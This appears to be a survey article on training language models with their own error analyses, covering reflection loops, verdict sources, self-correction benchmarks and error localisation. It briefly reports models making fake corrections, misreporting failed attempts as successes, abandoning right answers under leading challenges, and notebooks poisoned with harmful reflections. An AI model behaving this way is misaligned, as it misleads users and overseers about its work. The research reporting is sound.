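# Learning from a model's own reasoning failures: self-generated error analysis as a training signal

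## Labels, error analyses and the loop that connects them

Self-generated error analysis is a way of improving an AI model by having it write about its own mistakes. After failing to answer a question correctly, the model writes briefly about where its reasoning went wrong, why, and what to do instead. Developers then either add this text to the model's input on later questions or train the model on it. In most of these systems, an outside source, such as an answer key or a program's tests, still identifies the wrong answers. This raises the question of what the model's explanation adds when the outside source already supplies the right answer.

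### What the models take in and put out

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each prediction therefore depends on the earlier text, including what the model has already written, so a lesson pasted above a question can change the answer.

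A vision-language model takes images as well as text as input, and outputs text. In Qwen 2.5 VL, one of Alibaba's open models, one network turns the image into vectors, a smaller one adapts them, and the language model processes them alongside the vectors for words (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). *VTCBench* (2025) reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels takes up 784 tokens in the newer Qwen3-VL, so each token covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.

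A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, made up of the reasoning steps, any actions such as a web search, and the final answer. It may be five lines long for a school maths question.

We can change a model's next trajectory by changing its input or its weights, the numbers that training sets. Changing the input works immediately, but the effect lasts only while the changed text remains there. Training makes some outputs more likely from then on, whatever the input contains, but it requires access to the weights and the computing power to adjust them.

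### One mistake and three signals

Suppose we ask a model for the total discount when a shop cuts a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 10%. The model adds the two figures and answers 30%. The correct answer is 28%, because the first cut brings a $100 coat down to $80, and the second takes off 10% of $80, or $8, leaving $72.

A label is outside information about an answer. It can be a mark such as "wrong" or the correct answer itself, such as 28%. A verdict is the decision that the answer was wrong. It can be based on an answer key, or made by another model or by the same model rereading its work. In the last case, there is a verdict without a label.

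The mark carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome was predictable. For a model that gets nine questions in ten right, the average is about 0.47 bits. The mark also doesn't distinguish between different mistakes. Another attempt might multiply correctly to get 0.72 but answer 72%, which is the share of the price that remains, when the question asked for the fall. That attempt would get the same mark even though it needs a different correction. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes feedback in words at each reasoning step, describes the score as a many-to-one mapping that gives no hint of where or why the mistake happened. The problem is worse for long attempts. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts by rewarding the good ones, a single reward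 may arrive after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The correct answer gives more information. It rules out both 30% and 72%, and it shows that adding the percentages gave a result two points too high. But it doesn't identify the correct method, because "add the percentages, then subtract two points" also gives 28%.

An error analysis identifies the faulty step in a solution, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct step. For a problem with successive reductions of 20% and 10%, it might read: "I added percentages taken of different amounts; multiply the remaining fractions, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72." An error note is a shorter, more general version: "When percentage changes follow one another, multiply the fractions that remain after each change instead of adding the percentages." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction between the record of particular failed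 coding attempts and the general lesson "always check for empty inputs".

In a new problem, a price rises by 25% and then falls by 20%. Adding the percentages gives a rise of 5%, and the rule of subtracting two points gives 3%. Following the note gives the correct answer, no change, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.00. The old label, 28%, doesn't help with this problem.

The error analysis may be unnecessary, because a capable model might work out the rule for itself from the wrong and right answers set side by side. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found that models did better on maths problems, on average, when the prompt left out the explanations. GPT-4 had written those explanations, so the finding is stronger evidence against explanations in general than against those a model writes for itself.

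### What an analysis can add

Everything in an error analysis comes from the question x, the trajectory τ, the label ℓ and the model's weights θ. Take any fact W about the world. For someone who already has those four things, the analysis a carries no further information about W:

I(W; a | x, τ, ℓ, θ) = 0

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation is related to the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the information they hold about their source. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) raises it as the natural objection to any scheme in which a model improves without outside feedback.

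For example, suppose the model prices a $100 coat using a 7% sales tax when the true rate is 8.25%, a figure it never saw in training. It can't work out the true rate by reflection if it is told only that its answer is wrong. If it is also given the correct answer, $108.25, it can calculate the rate and write it down for next time. That note would be useful, but the rate in it came from the label.

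Self-generated error analysis is still worth doing, mainly because the theorem ignores the computation needed to reach an answer. A model can have all the information an answer requires and still fail to produce it on a given attempt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information for an observer with limited computing power, and under that measure computation can create information. The psychologist Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, gives the example of rewriting a Roman numeral in Arabic digits, which leaves the number unchanged but makes it much easier to see whether it is even. She also gives an exchange in which GPT-4 denied that 420 is 60% of 700, then worked out 0.60 × 700 = 420 and retracted its denial without anyone correcting it.

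The discount mistake looks like this kind of failure. A model that adds 20 and 10 can very likely state, when asked, that the second discount applies to a smaller amount. It had the rule in its weights but didn't use it in the attempt. In an analysis, the model can state the rule, connect it to the step that went wrong, and word it so that it applies to other questions.

There is decent evidence that models can produce better answers than they usually give. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the one the model assigned the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this answer often beat the model's ordinary one. The result supports the premise that models have hidden knowledge, but no model wrote an explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether written analysis is a good way to get at that knowledge.

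When the model's weights don't contain the rule, its analysis is a guess, though it may be a fluent one. The knock-off-two-points rule, for example, accounts for the label perfectly. A loop with no outside labels can also stop improving the model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero, a system in which a model trains on questions it generates and treats its own most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked in round 4 and then declined through round 15. R-Zero involves no error analysis, but an analysis written inside such a loop would be limited to the same information.

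### The loop

The full procedure has six steps, here with the discount question.

1. Attempt: the solver, the model that answers the questions, produces a trajectory ending in 30%.
2. Verdict: a checker compares 30% with the answer key and returns "wrong".
3. Analysis: the analyst reads the question, the trajectory and the label, and writes that the solver added percentages of different amounts. The analyst can be the same model under a different instruction, and only then is the analysis self-generated.
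4. Storage: the system shortens the analysis to a note and files it, or turns it into training examples.
5. Reuse: the question about the 25% rise arrives, and the solver answers it with the note in its input or with the retrained weights.
6. Check: developers compare accuracy with and without the lesson, and drop it if it does not help.

The most common short version of the loop stays on a single task. Shen, Shen and Yao (2026), in *CoMem*, write it as y_k ~ p_θ(· | x, r_1, …, r_{k−1}). With its parameters θ fixed, the model generates its k-th attempt y_k from the task x and all its reflections r on earlier failures. They add that the reflections tend to restate one explanation, because the model that failed also writes them.

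This short version almost removes the check, since the loop stops once the verdict is "right". A solver can reach that verdict by luck. Even without a lesson, one with a one-in-three chance on each attempt will succeed at least once in two further tries 56% of the time.

### Where a lesson can be kept

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, sort the ways of recovering from a mistake by where the lesson is stored. If the system only samples new attempts, the lesson isn't stored anywhere. If the lesson is kept in the current input, it helps with the retry but is lost when the session ends. It can also be saved in a text file that later sessions load. This is the simplest form of a notebook, a collection of error notes stored outside the weights. Larger notebook systems retrieve only the notes that resemble the new question. Finally, the lesson can be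 stored in the weights, which they do by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model.

The comparison used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that require actions such as searching the web and reading files.

| Where the lesson went | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First attempt, before any repair | 38.8% |
| Nowhere (success in at least one of three attempts) | 49.7% |
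| Current input | about 45.5% |
| Weights, one adapter per lesson | 55.8% |

The figure for the current input follows from their statement that adapters did 10.3 points better. The text file also did worse than the adapters.

Surprisingly, reflections in the input did worse than plain retrying, although the two conditions may not have had the same number of tries. The adapter result also slightly overstates the adapter's benefit, because seven of that system's 28 recoveries came from a last attempt with the adapter removed.

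Lessons stored as text and lessons stored in weights differ in more than accuracy. People can read a text lesson and use it with a different model, but it takes up room in the input. The complete trajectories and reflections from GAIA would have been more than ten times the Qwen model's input limit. An adapter takes up no room in the input, but training it requires graphics processors, and it works only with the model it was trained for.

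### Origins

The loop developed over about a year and a half. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning on many questions, then trained the model on the reasoning that reached the right answer. For each failed question, STaR supplied the correct answer as a hint, had the model write new reasoning towards it, and trained the model on the result as though there had been no hint. This brought a 6-billion-parameter model to 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger. STaR learns from failed questions but discards the failed reasoning. On the discount question, it would train the model on reasoning that reaches 28%, without mentioning the mistake of adding the discounts.

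In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and a third component uses both to write a reflection on the failed attempt for the next try at the same task. The memory usually holds one to three reflections. The paper calls the reflection "more informative than scalar rewards", which is fair as a description of its form, but the reflection contains no evidence beyond the trajectory, the score and the model's own knowledge. The paper also includes an early version of the comparison that matters most here, testing whether a reflection helps more than the last trajectory alone. On questions about Wikipedia passages, adding the reflection raised the score by 8 percentage points over showing only the trajectory. The reasoning tests used 100 questions, so the gap is about eight questions.

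Reflexion used each lesson only on the task that produced it. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies lessons to new tasks. It shows a model a failed and a successful trajectory for the same task, and the model adds, edits, upvotes or downvotes entries in a running list of insights. A new insight starts with a count of two and is removed when its count reaches zero. GPT-4 wrote the insights by default, so they are not strictly self-generated when another model solves the tasks.

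*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested the loop without an external check on whether answers were correct. One model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. This worked well for tasks such as improving a dialogue reply, but in maths it raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty was in noticing mistakes, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an external source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

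## Deciding which answers were wrong

Every error analysis starts from a verdict on whether an answer is right, and that verdict can be wrong. The loop never examines the mistake in a wrong answer it accepts, and when it rejects a right answer, the analyst has to explain an error that doesn't exist. A language model can easily write a plausible explanation anyway. A verdict can come from an answer key, a program's tests, a separate judge model, agreement among several attempts, or the solver's own assessment. These sources are listed from most to least independent of the solver, and the human labour they require decreases in the same order.

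### Answer keys and tests

An answer key takes the most work of any source, because someone has to work out the answers in advance. Keys occasionally contain mistakes, and software that compares strings may reject 0.28 when the key has 28%. A larger weakness is that a key covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass. For example, a solver that adds 20 and 10 and then arbitrarily subtracts 2 gets 28% and is marked correct. On a question with four options, blind guessing passes a quarter of the time.

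Tests do the same job for code. They run the solver's program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A failed test also shows the analyst the input and the wrong output. When tests are wrong, they are usually too lenient. For example, a function that wrongly adds discount percentages together will pass any test with only one discount. Agents, which are models that act through software, also get some rough feedback without anyone writing tests. If an agent's code crashes, the trajectory includes the error message.

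### Judges, votes and self-assessment

A judge model reads the question and the trajectory and decides whether the attempt succeeded. This takes one more model call and no human labour. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge for a notebook system whose agents browse websites and repair software. The judge never sees the correct outcome. On a set of online-shopping tasks, its verdicts matched the true outcomes 72.7% of the time. A judge that always answered "success" would have scored about 50%, because the agent succeeded on about half of those tasks.

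Voting means sampling several attempts and treating the most frequent answer as correct. Each extra attempt takes more compute. Voting works when mistakes are spread over many different answers, but fails when they cluster on one. Suppose a solver answers the discount question with 30%, which is wrong, six times in ten and with the correct 28% the other four. Adding attempts then makes voting less accurate, raising the chance of a wrong majority from 65% with three attempts to 79% with fifteen.

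Training on the vote also pushes the model hardest toward each winning attempt when the vote is least trustworthy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows this for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against the others on the same question. An attempt that agrees with the vote gets a weight of √((1−f)/f), where f is the share of attempts that gave the winning answer. If 12 of 16 attempts agree, the weight is 0.58. If only 4 agree and the other 12 are split among other answers, it is 1.73. The paper's remedy includes abstaining on questions where agreement is weak.

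The simplest option is to have the solver judge its own attempt. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) rebuilt ReasoningBank this way. The model that made the attempt also reads the task and trajectory and returns "success" or "failure" with a short reason. That verdict determines which of two instructions the model gets for writing the note. If the verdict is wrong, the model gets the wrong instruction and may end up explaining how a failed attempt succeeded.

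### Who gives the verdict in practice

The table covers the systems from the early history of the loop and several later ones. RCI (2023) has a model criticise and improve its own answers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which keeps a growing playbook of lessons, and compared it with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier notebook in which the model curates its own memory. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) compares groups of attempts at a question and stores the lessons as text. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) is a successor to ACE.

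| System | Source of the verdict | Does the analyst see the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | Answer key | Yes, as a hint |
| RCI and Reflexion, on reasoning questions | Answer key | No |
| ExpeL | The benchmark's own scoring | Indirectly, in a successful attempt |
| ACE, on finance questions | Answer key | Yes |
| Training-Free GRPO | Answer key | Yes |
| Meta Context Engineering | Answer key, where one exists | Yes, where one exists |
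| ACE, on agent tasks without labels | Results of running code | No |
| ReasoningBank | Judge model | No |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | The solver | No |
| Self-Refine | The solver | No |

Only the last three systems rely on a model alone to judge answers. ACE (on finance questions) and Training-Free GRPO also have versions that work without labels, but both do better on average when given the correct answers.

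### How much early self-correction owed to the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of what happens without the answer key. It introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its own answer with no outside information about whether it was right. Each model was given three prompts: answer the question, review the answer for problems, then answer again using the review. It could review and revise its answer up to twice. In one condition, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, while in the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

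| Model and test | First answer | After review, key ends the loop | After two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every gain became a loss. Each GPT-4 row is based on 200 questions, so the two-point drop in the last row is four questions, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

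Guessing could also account for much of the gain with the key. The commonsense questions have five options, so a solver that knows its answer is wrong can pick another at random, then a third if that fails. Those two guesses would fix half of the wrong answers on average, raising GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning. It reached 89.7%, while GPT-4 did worse than guessing would have. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) found that merely telling a model its earlier answer was wrong improved its second attempt on multiple-choice exams, and elimination probably explains some of that improvement too.

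Guessing can't explain the gain in maths, where GPT-3.5 repaired about 35% of its wrong answers, but fresh attempts might have done as well. Huang and colleagues compared independent attempts with debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate reached 83.0% on school maths using nine responses, while a simple vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

They also objected that anyone who already has the answers has little reason to run the model. This objection is fair when the system retries the same question, but it is much weaker when the system keeps a notebook of lessons, because developers can use an answer key on training questions and then apply the lessons to questions that have no key.

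### Repairing and spoiling answers

A simple calculation explains most of these losses. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that a review repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then:

(1 − a) × r − a × s

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy, and when it revises its answers it corrects 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 8% of the right ones. Out of 100 questions, it corrects 4 answers and spoils 6.4, so its accuracy falls by 2.4 points. If an outside check identifies the right answers and the model leaves them unchanged, its accuracy rises by 4 points. Without that check, the model breaks even if it spoils 5% of its right answers.

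The break-even rate is r(1 − a)/a, where r is the repair rate and a is the model's accuracy, so it shrinks as the model improves. At 95% accuracy, with the same repair rate, the model loses accuracy overall if it spoils more than about 1% of its right answers, so a better solver needs a much more reliable verdict on which answers are wrong.

A model can change its wrong answers more readily than its right ones and still lose accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models by challenging their answers with phrases like "Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. But 88.4% of its initial answers were right, so right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than seven to one, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points. The average fall across the ten models was 17 points. Some of the challenges were leading,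 such as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong.

Two other studies fit the same calculation. In *Self-Contrast* (2024), reflection corrected 48 of 317 wrong answers (15%). *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) sampled several candidate answers per question and grouped the questions by how many candidates were right. The point at which reflection began to hurt varied with the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, reflection helped only when most candidates, but not all, were wrong. On medium questions, it often hurt when at least half were right, and on hard questions, it hurt only when all of them were right.

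In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) attributed the drop in accuracy after self-correction to the prompts, because an instruction to "find problems" suggests that there are some. They used neutral wording instead and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Averaged over their datasets, self-correction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 89.1% to 80.5% with the old wording and raised it to 89.7% with the new wording. The gains for their four main models ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 points.

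This accounts for the worst of the earlier losses, but the remaining results differ little. Huang and colleagues had also tried a fairly neutral instruction, to verify the answer and explain, and GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by half a point on both tests, or one question in 200. With neutral prompts, Liu and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's score on school maths by 0.3 points. Voting over three fresh answers is a better use of the three calls that a review takes. In the earlier paper, it raised the score of an older version of GPT-3.5 on the same test by 5.8 points.

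### Reasoning models

Most of those models are obsolete. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. These models often write "wait" and recheck a step without being prompted, but this does not necessarily mean that they detect errors reliably.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-correction by planting errors. They stopped each solution after 100 tokens, had another model insert a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and let the solver continue as though it had written the mistake itself. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3% on school maths, and from 91.9% to 90.0% on harder competition problems. The other six models lost an average of 61.6 points on school maths. One of them, QwQ, also a reasoning model,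 scored 66.4% when the planted error was in its own text and 24.0% when another model had written the opening, so its ability to catch errors seems to depend on the text being in a familiar style.

Planted slips are probably easier to catch than a model's own mistakes, as the team acknowledged. A solver can catch a changed number by rereading the question, but rereading won't expose a misconception, such as the belief that percentages can simply be added. Newer papers also report weaker self-correction. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models fixed a planted error while continuing the answer in 27% of cases. *FoE* (2026) examined reasoning models' natural errors in responses that contain second and third solutions after the first. Reflection corrected very few of these errors, and in the later solutions, refusals to correct and fake corrections became more common than real ones.

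*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of what models gain from a second look at a finished answer. Five models took a four-option maths test, and each was then shown its earlier answer and asked to agree or disagree. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while the other four models stayed level or lost a little. Four of the five did statistically no better or worse than if they had answered again, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. Human crowdworkers on the same task improved from 83% to 88% on average.

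The models revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their errors, but the revisions did not raise accuracy. The team then told each model whether its answer was right or wrong. With this outside information, the models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers and corrected 17% to 41% of their wrong ones. Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 81.6%, the same four-point gain as in the worked example. The gain came from correcting wrong answers while losing almost no right ones, but the model corrected only 17% of its wrong answers, about half the rate expected from random guessing among the other three options.

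Even with a perfect verdict on each answer, between 59% and 83% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. To be more useful than a verdict alone, an error analysis has to help the model correct some of these.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result with newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They reported repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. The rates below instead divide repaired answers by wrong first answers, and spoiled answers by right first answers. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge.

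| Model and test | First answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even spoiling | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open questions | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 2.2% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% | +1.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 31% | +1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 36% | −0.5 points |

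Only the first of these four changes is statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy doesn't fall on the open questions, mainly because it hardly ever changes a right answer to a wrong one. Its repair rate there is lower than Claude Haiku's. The two models at around 35% accuracy can change more than a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones and still end up with roughly the same accuracy, because they have so few right answers to begin with.

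The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0% on these, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Across the BBEH tasks, gains were also larger where two other models had rated the answers as easier to check. This makes sense, since a model that can check each condition can test an answer almost as a program would. Stav and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from using the same computation for fresh attempts, so the smaller ones may have no practical value.

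My reading of the 2023 dispute would have been that intrinsic review does harm.

Newer measurements show less harm from asking a model to review its answers. Strong models now keep most of their correct answers, so a review does little damage to accuracy, but it also helps little unless the answer is easy to check.

### Notebooks built on the model's own verdicts

A model that reviews a single answer and wrongly judges it incorrect can spoil only that answer. But if the model saves a false lesson from that mistake in a notebook, the lesson can affect every later question for which the model retrieves it.

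False alarms also make up a growing share of the error analyses as the solver improves. Suppose a judge catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. If the solver gets 80 of 100 questions right, the judge flags, on average, 14 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so 36% of the error analyses describe errors that never happened. If the solver gets 95 right, the judge flags 3.5 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones, and the share rises to 73%.

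A few studies have run the same system with and without labels. The most useful is by Zhang and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3.1 for every role. They tested the system on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks involving everyday apps; FiNER, where the task is to choose the right tag out of 139 for items in financial documents; and Formula, which involves financial calculations.

| System and test | No notebook | Analyst sees correct answers | No correct answers |
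|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% |
| ACE, FiNER | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| ACE, Formula | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, FiNER | 70.7% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Formula | 67.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% |

On AppWorld, ACE kept nearly all of its gain without labels. The agent's code either ran or failed, which gave the analyst outside evidence even though the paper counts the condition as label-free. FiNER had no such evidence, and the model did worse with either notebook than with none. A model that doesn't know which of 139 tags applies can't work it out by reflection, just as it couldn't work out the sales tax rate in the earlier example. On Formula, ACE did slightly better without the answers, while Dynamic Cheatsheet did much worse. The calculations may be easier for the model to check, but that wouldn't explain why only one system benefited.

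*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* found a smaller difference. On a subset of web-search questions, the system scored 68.6% with correct answers and 66.7% without them. Without correct answers, the model compared its attempts with one another, which works as an informal vote.

In both comparisons, an analyst with the correct answer gets a reliable verdict and also learns what the answer should have been, so the scores can't separate the two benefits. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the verdict. They randomly flipped a set share of the shopping tasks' true outcomes to simulate judges with accuracies from 50% to 100%. The true outcomes gave the best results, but success rates were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, which suggests that their real judge, at 72.7%, was accurate enough.

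One likely reason is that much of ReasoningBank's benefit doesn't depend on failures. Without a notebook, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of the shopping tasks. Notes from successful attempts alone raised this to 46.5%, and adding notes from failures raised it to 49.7%. Advice such as checking every page of search results is also useful whether or not the attempt behind it succeeded. Another reason is that random flips are less harmful than real errors, because a real judge tends to be wrong about the same kind of task repeatedly, so its false lessons can reinforce each other.

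Evidence on how much a false lesson hurts is mixed. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, put wrong reasoning steps into worked examples whose final answers were right. On addition in base 9, GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with clean examples, 23.2% with a few wrong steps and 6.0% with many. These drops may overstate the harm from a false lesson, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and a worked example is a stronger template than a one-line note. Zhang and colleagues found that ACE was much more robust. With harmful reflections mixed in, it still scored higher than the model without a notebook unless every update was adversarial. On FiNER, however, the model's own unchecked lessons lowered ACE's score even though nobody had planted harmful ones.

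## Finding the error and stating its cause

Besides reaching a correct verdict, the analyst has to find the first wrong step in the trajectory, identify the type of error, explain why the solver made it, and state what to do instead. On the discount question, the cause is the least certain part, because the solver may have calculated both discounts from the original price or may just have made a careless mistake. The location is the easiest part to test, because people can mark the first wrong step in advance and compare it with the step the analyst picks.

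Designers also choose whether the analyst sees the correct answer or only the verdict, whether it is the solver itself or a stronger model, and whether it reads one failure or a batch. In one prompt from *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the solver is the analyst and receives only the question, its own numbered steps and the fact that its final answer is wrong. It must name exactly one step without solving the problem again, and the prompt includes the instruction "Find the originating step, not just the symptom".

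### Where errors begin

An error can show up several steps after the solver makes it. If the solver wrongly writes "the total cut is 30%" and then "so the $100 coat costs $70", a checker might accept the first line and object only to the second, which gives a price to check. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this weakness in checkers that review a solution one step at a time.

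Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied when errors start. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from two maths competitions. They split each trajectory at its blank lines, Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. Over 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid segments came in the first 30% of the trajectory. In 43.5% of trajectories, only one segment was invalid. The model then continued with reasoning that made sense line by line but relied on the early mistake.

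The 85% figure probably overstates how early the errors come. It measures position as a share of total length, and the failed trajectories ran much longer than the successful ones, mostly after the error. For example, a mistake at segment 12 of what should have been a 20-segment solution comes 60% of the way through, but if the model continues to segment 60, the same mistake comes at 20%. The figure also comes from one very small model, and larger ones may fail differently.

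The same study sampled several new continuations from the last valid segment of failed trajectories. In more than 20% of these trajectories, at least one continuation reached the right answer. These are the best cases for self-generated analysis, since the model could solve the problem from that point. In the rest, knowing where the error began would not have been enough to reach the right answer, at least within that number of tries.

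Errors also spread in agents' trajectories. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in software repair, terminal use and biological data analysis, and had people mark the first mistake in each. In software repair, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Faulty actions, such as commands that the computer rejected, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were fresh errors, and the rest followed from something earlier. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were fresh. An analyst that blames the rejected command will therefore often miss the false belief that led to it.

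In about 43% of the failed runs, there was no first wrong step because the problem built up gradually over several weak decisions. A model asked for exactly one step number will still give one for these runs.

### Locating the first wrong step

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates finding a mistake from fixing it. Its dataset has 2,186 trajectories that Google's PaLM 2 wrote on five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking shuffled objects. The task was to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% on its own trajectories, which is the result closest to self-generated analysis. Human annotators with no special training agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they marked.

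More recent studies test newer models on harder material. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models on their agent runs. The table shows how the best model performed in each case without access to the correct solution.

| Study | Material | Average steps | Best model | Finds the exact first error |
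|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivatsa and colleagues | School maths | 6 | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% |
| Srivatsa and colleagues | Harder maths | 13 | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 42.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Biological data analysis | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software repair | 28 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Terminal tasks | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |

Long trajectories are clearly harder, but part of the low score on agent runs comes from the models also having to judge which runs had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 70.6% of the failed software runs as containing a mistake and found the right step in about 38% of those. A loop with a reliable verdict on each run would remove the missed failures, but most of the locations would probably still be wrong. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. Coming within three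 steps may be close enough for writing a general lesson, but not for rewinding a run to just before the mistake.

Judging steps separately is easier than finding the first bad one. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests models on the trajectories of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. A seemingly good score for finding the first error can also mean little without a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of runs by AI agents doing science, 68.1% of first errors came at the first tool call, partly because of how the test software was set up. A program that always picks the first tool call would therefore score 68.1% there.

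The newest result is much more favourable. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read other models' incorrect solutions without seeing the correct answers, marked the errors and wrote a minimal replacement for each repairable step. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48. It confirmed 42 of the errors and judged the repairs to be right for 33 of those, or 69% of the sample. But Sol judged whether each marked step was a real error, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it was the first error. Sol may also share some of Astra's blind spots.

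### Showing the analyst the right answer

Giving the analysing model a worked solution helps, but less than one might expect. LearnLM-1.5-Pro's score rose from 54.9% to 64.1% on school maths and from 42.5% to 49.7% on the harder problems. One reason the gains are limited is that a reference solution often follows a different method, so its steps don't match the ones being checked. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had the models first rewrite the solution to follow the student's approach, which helped most of them further.

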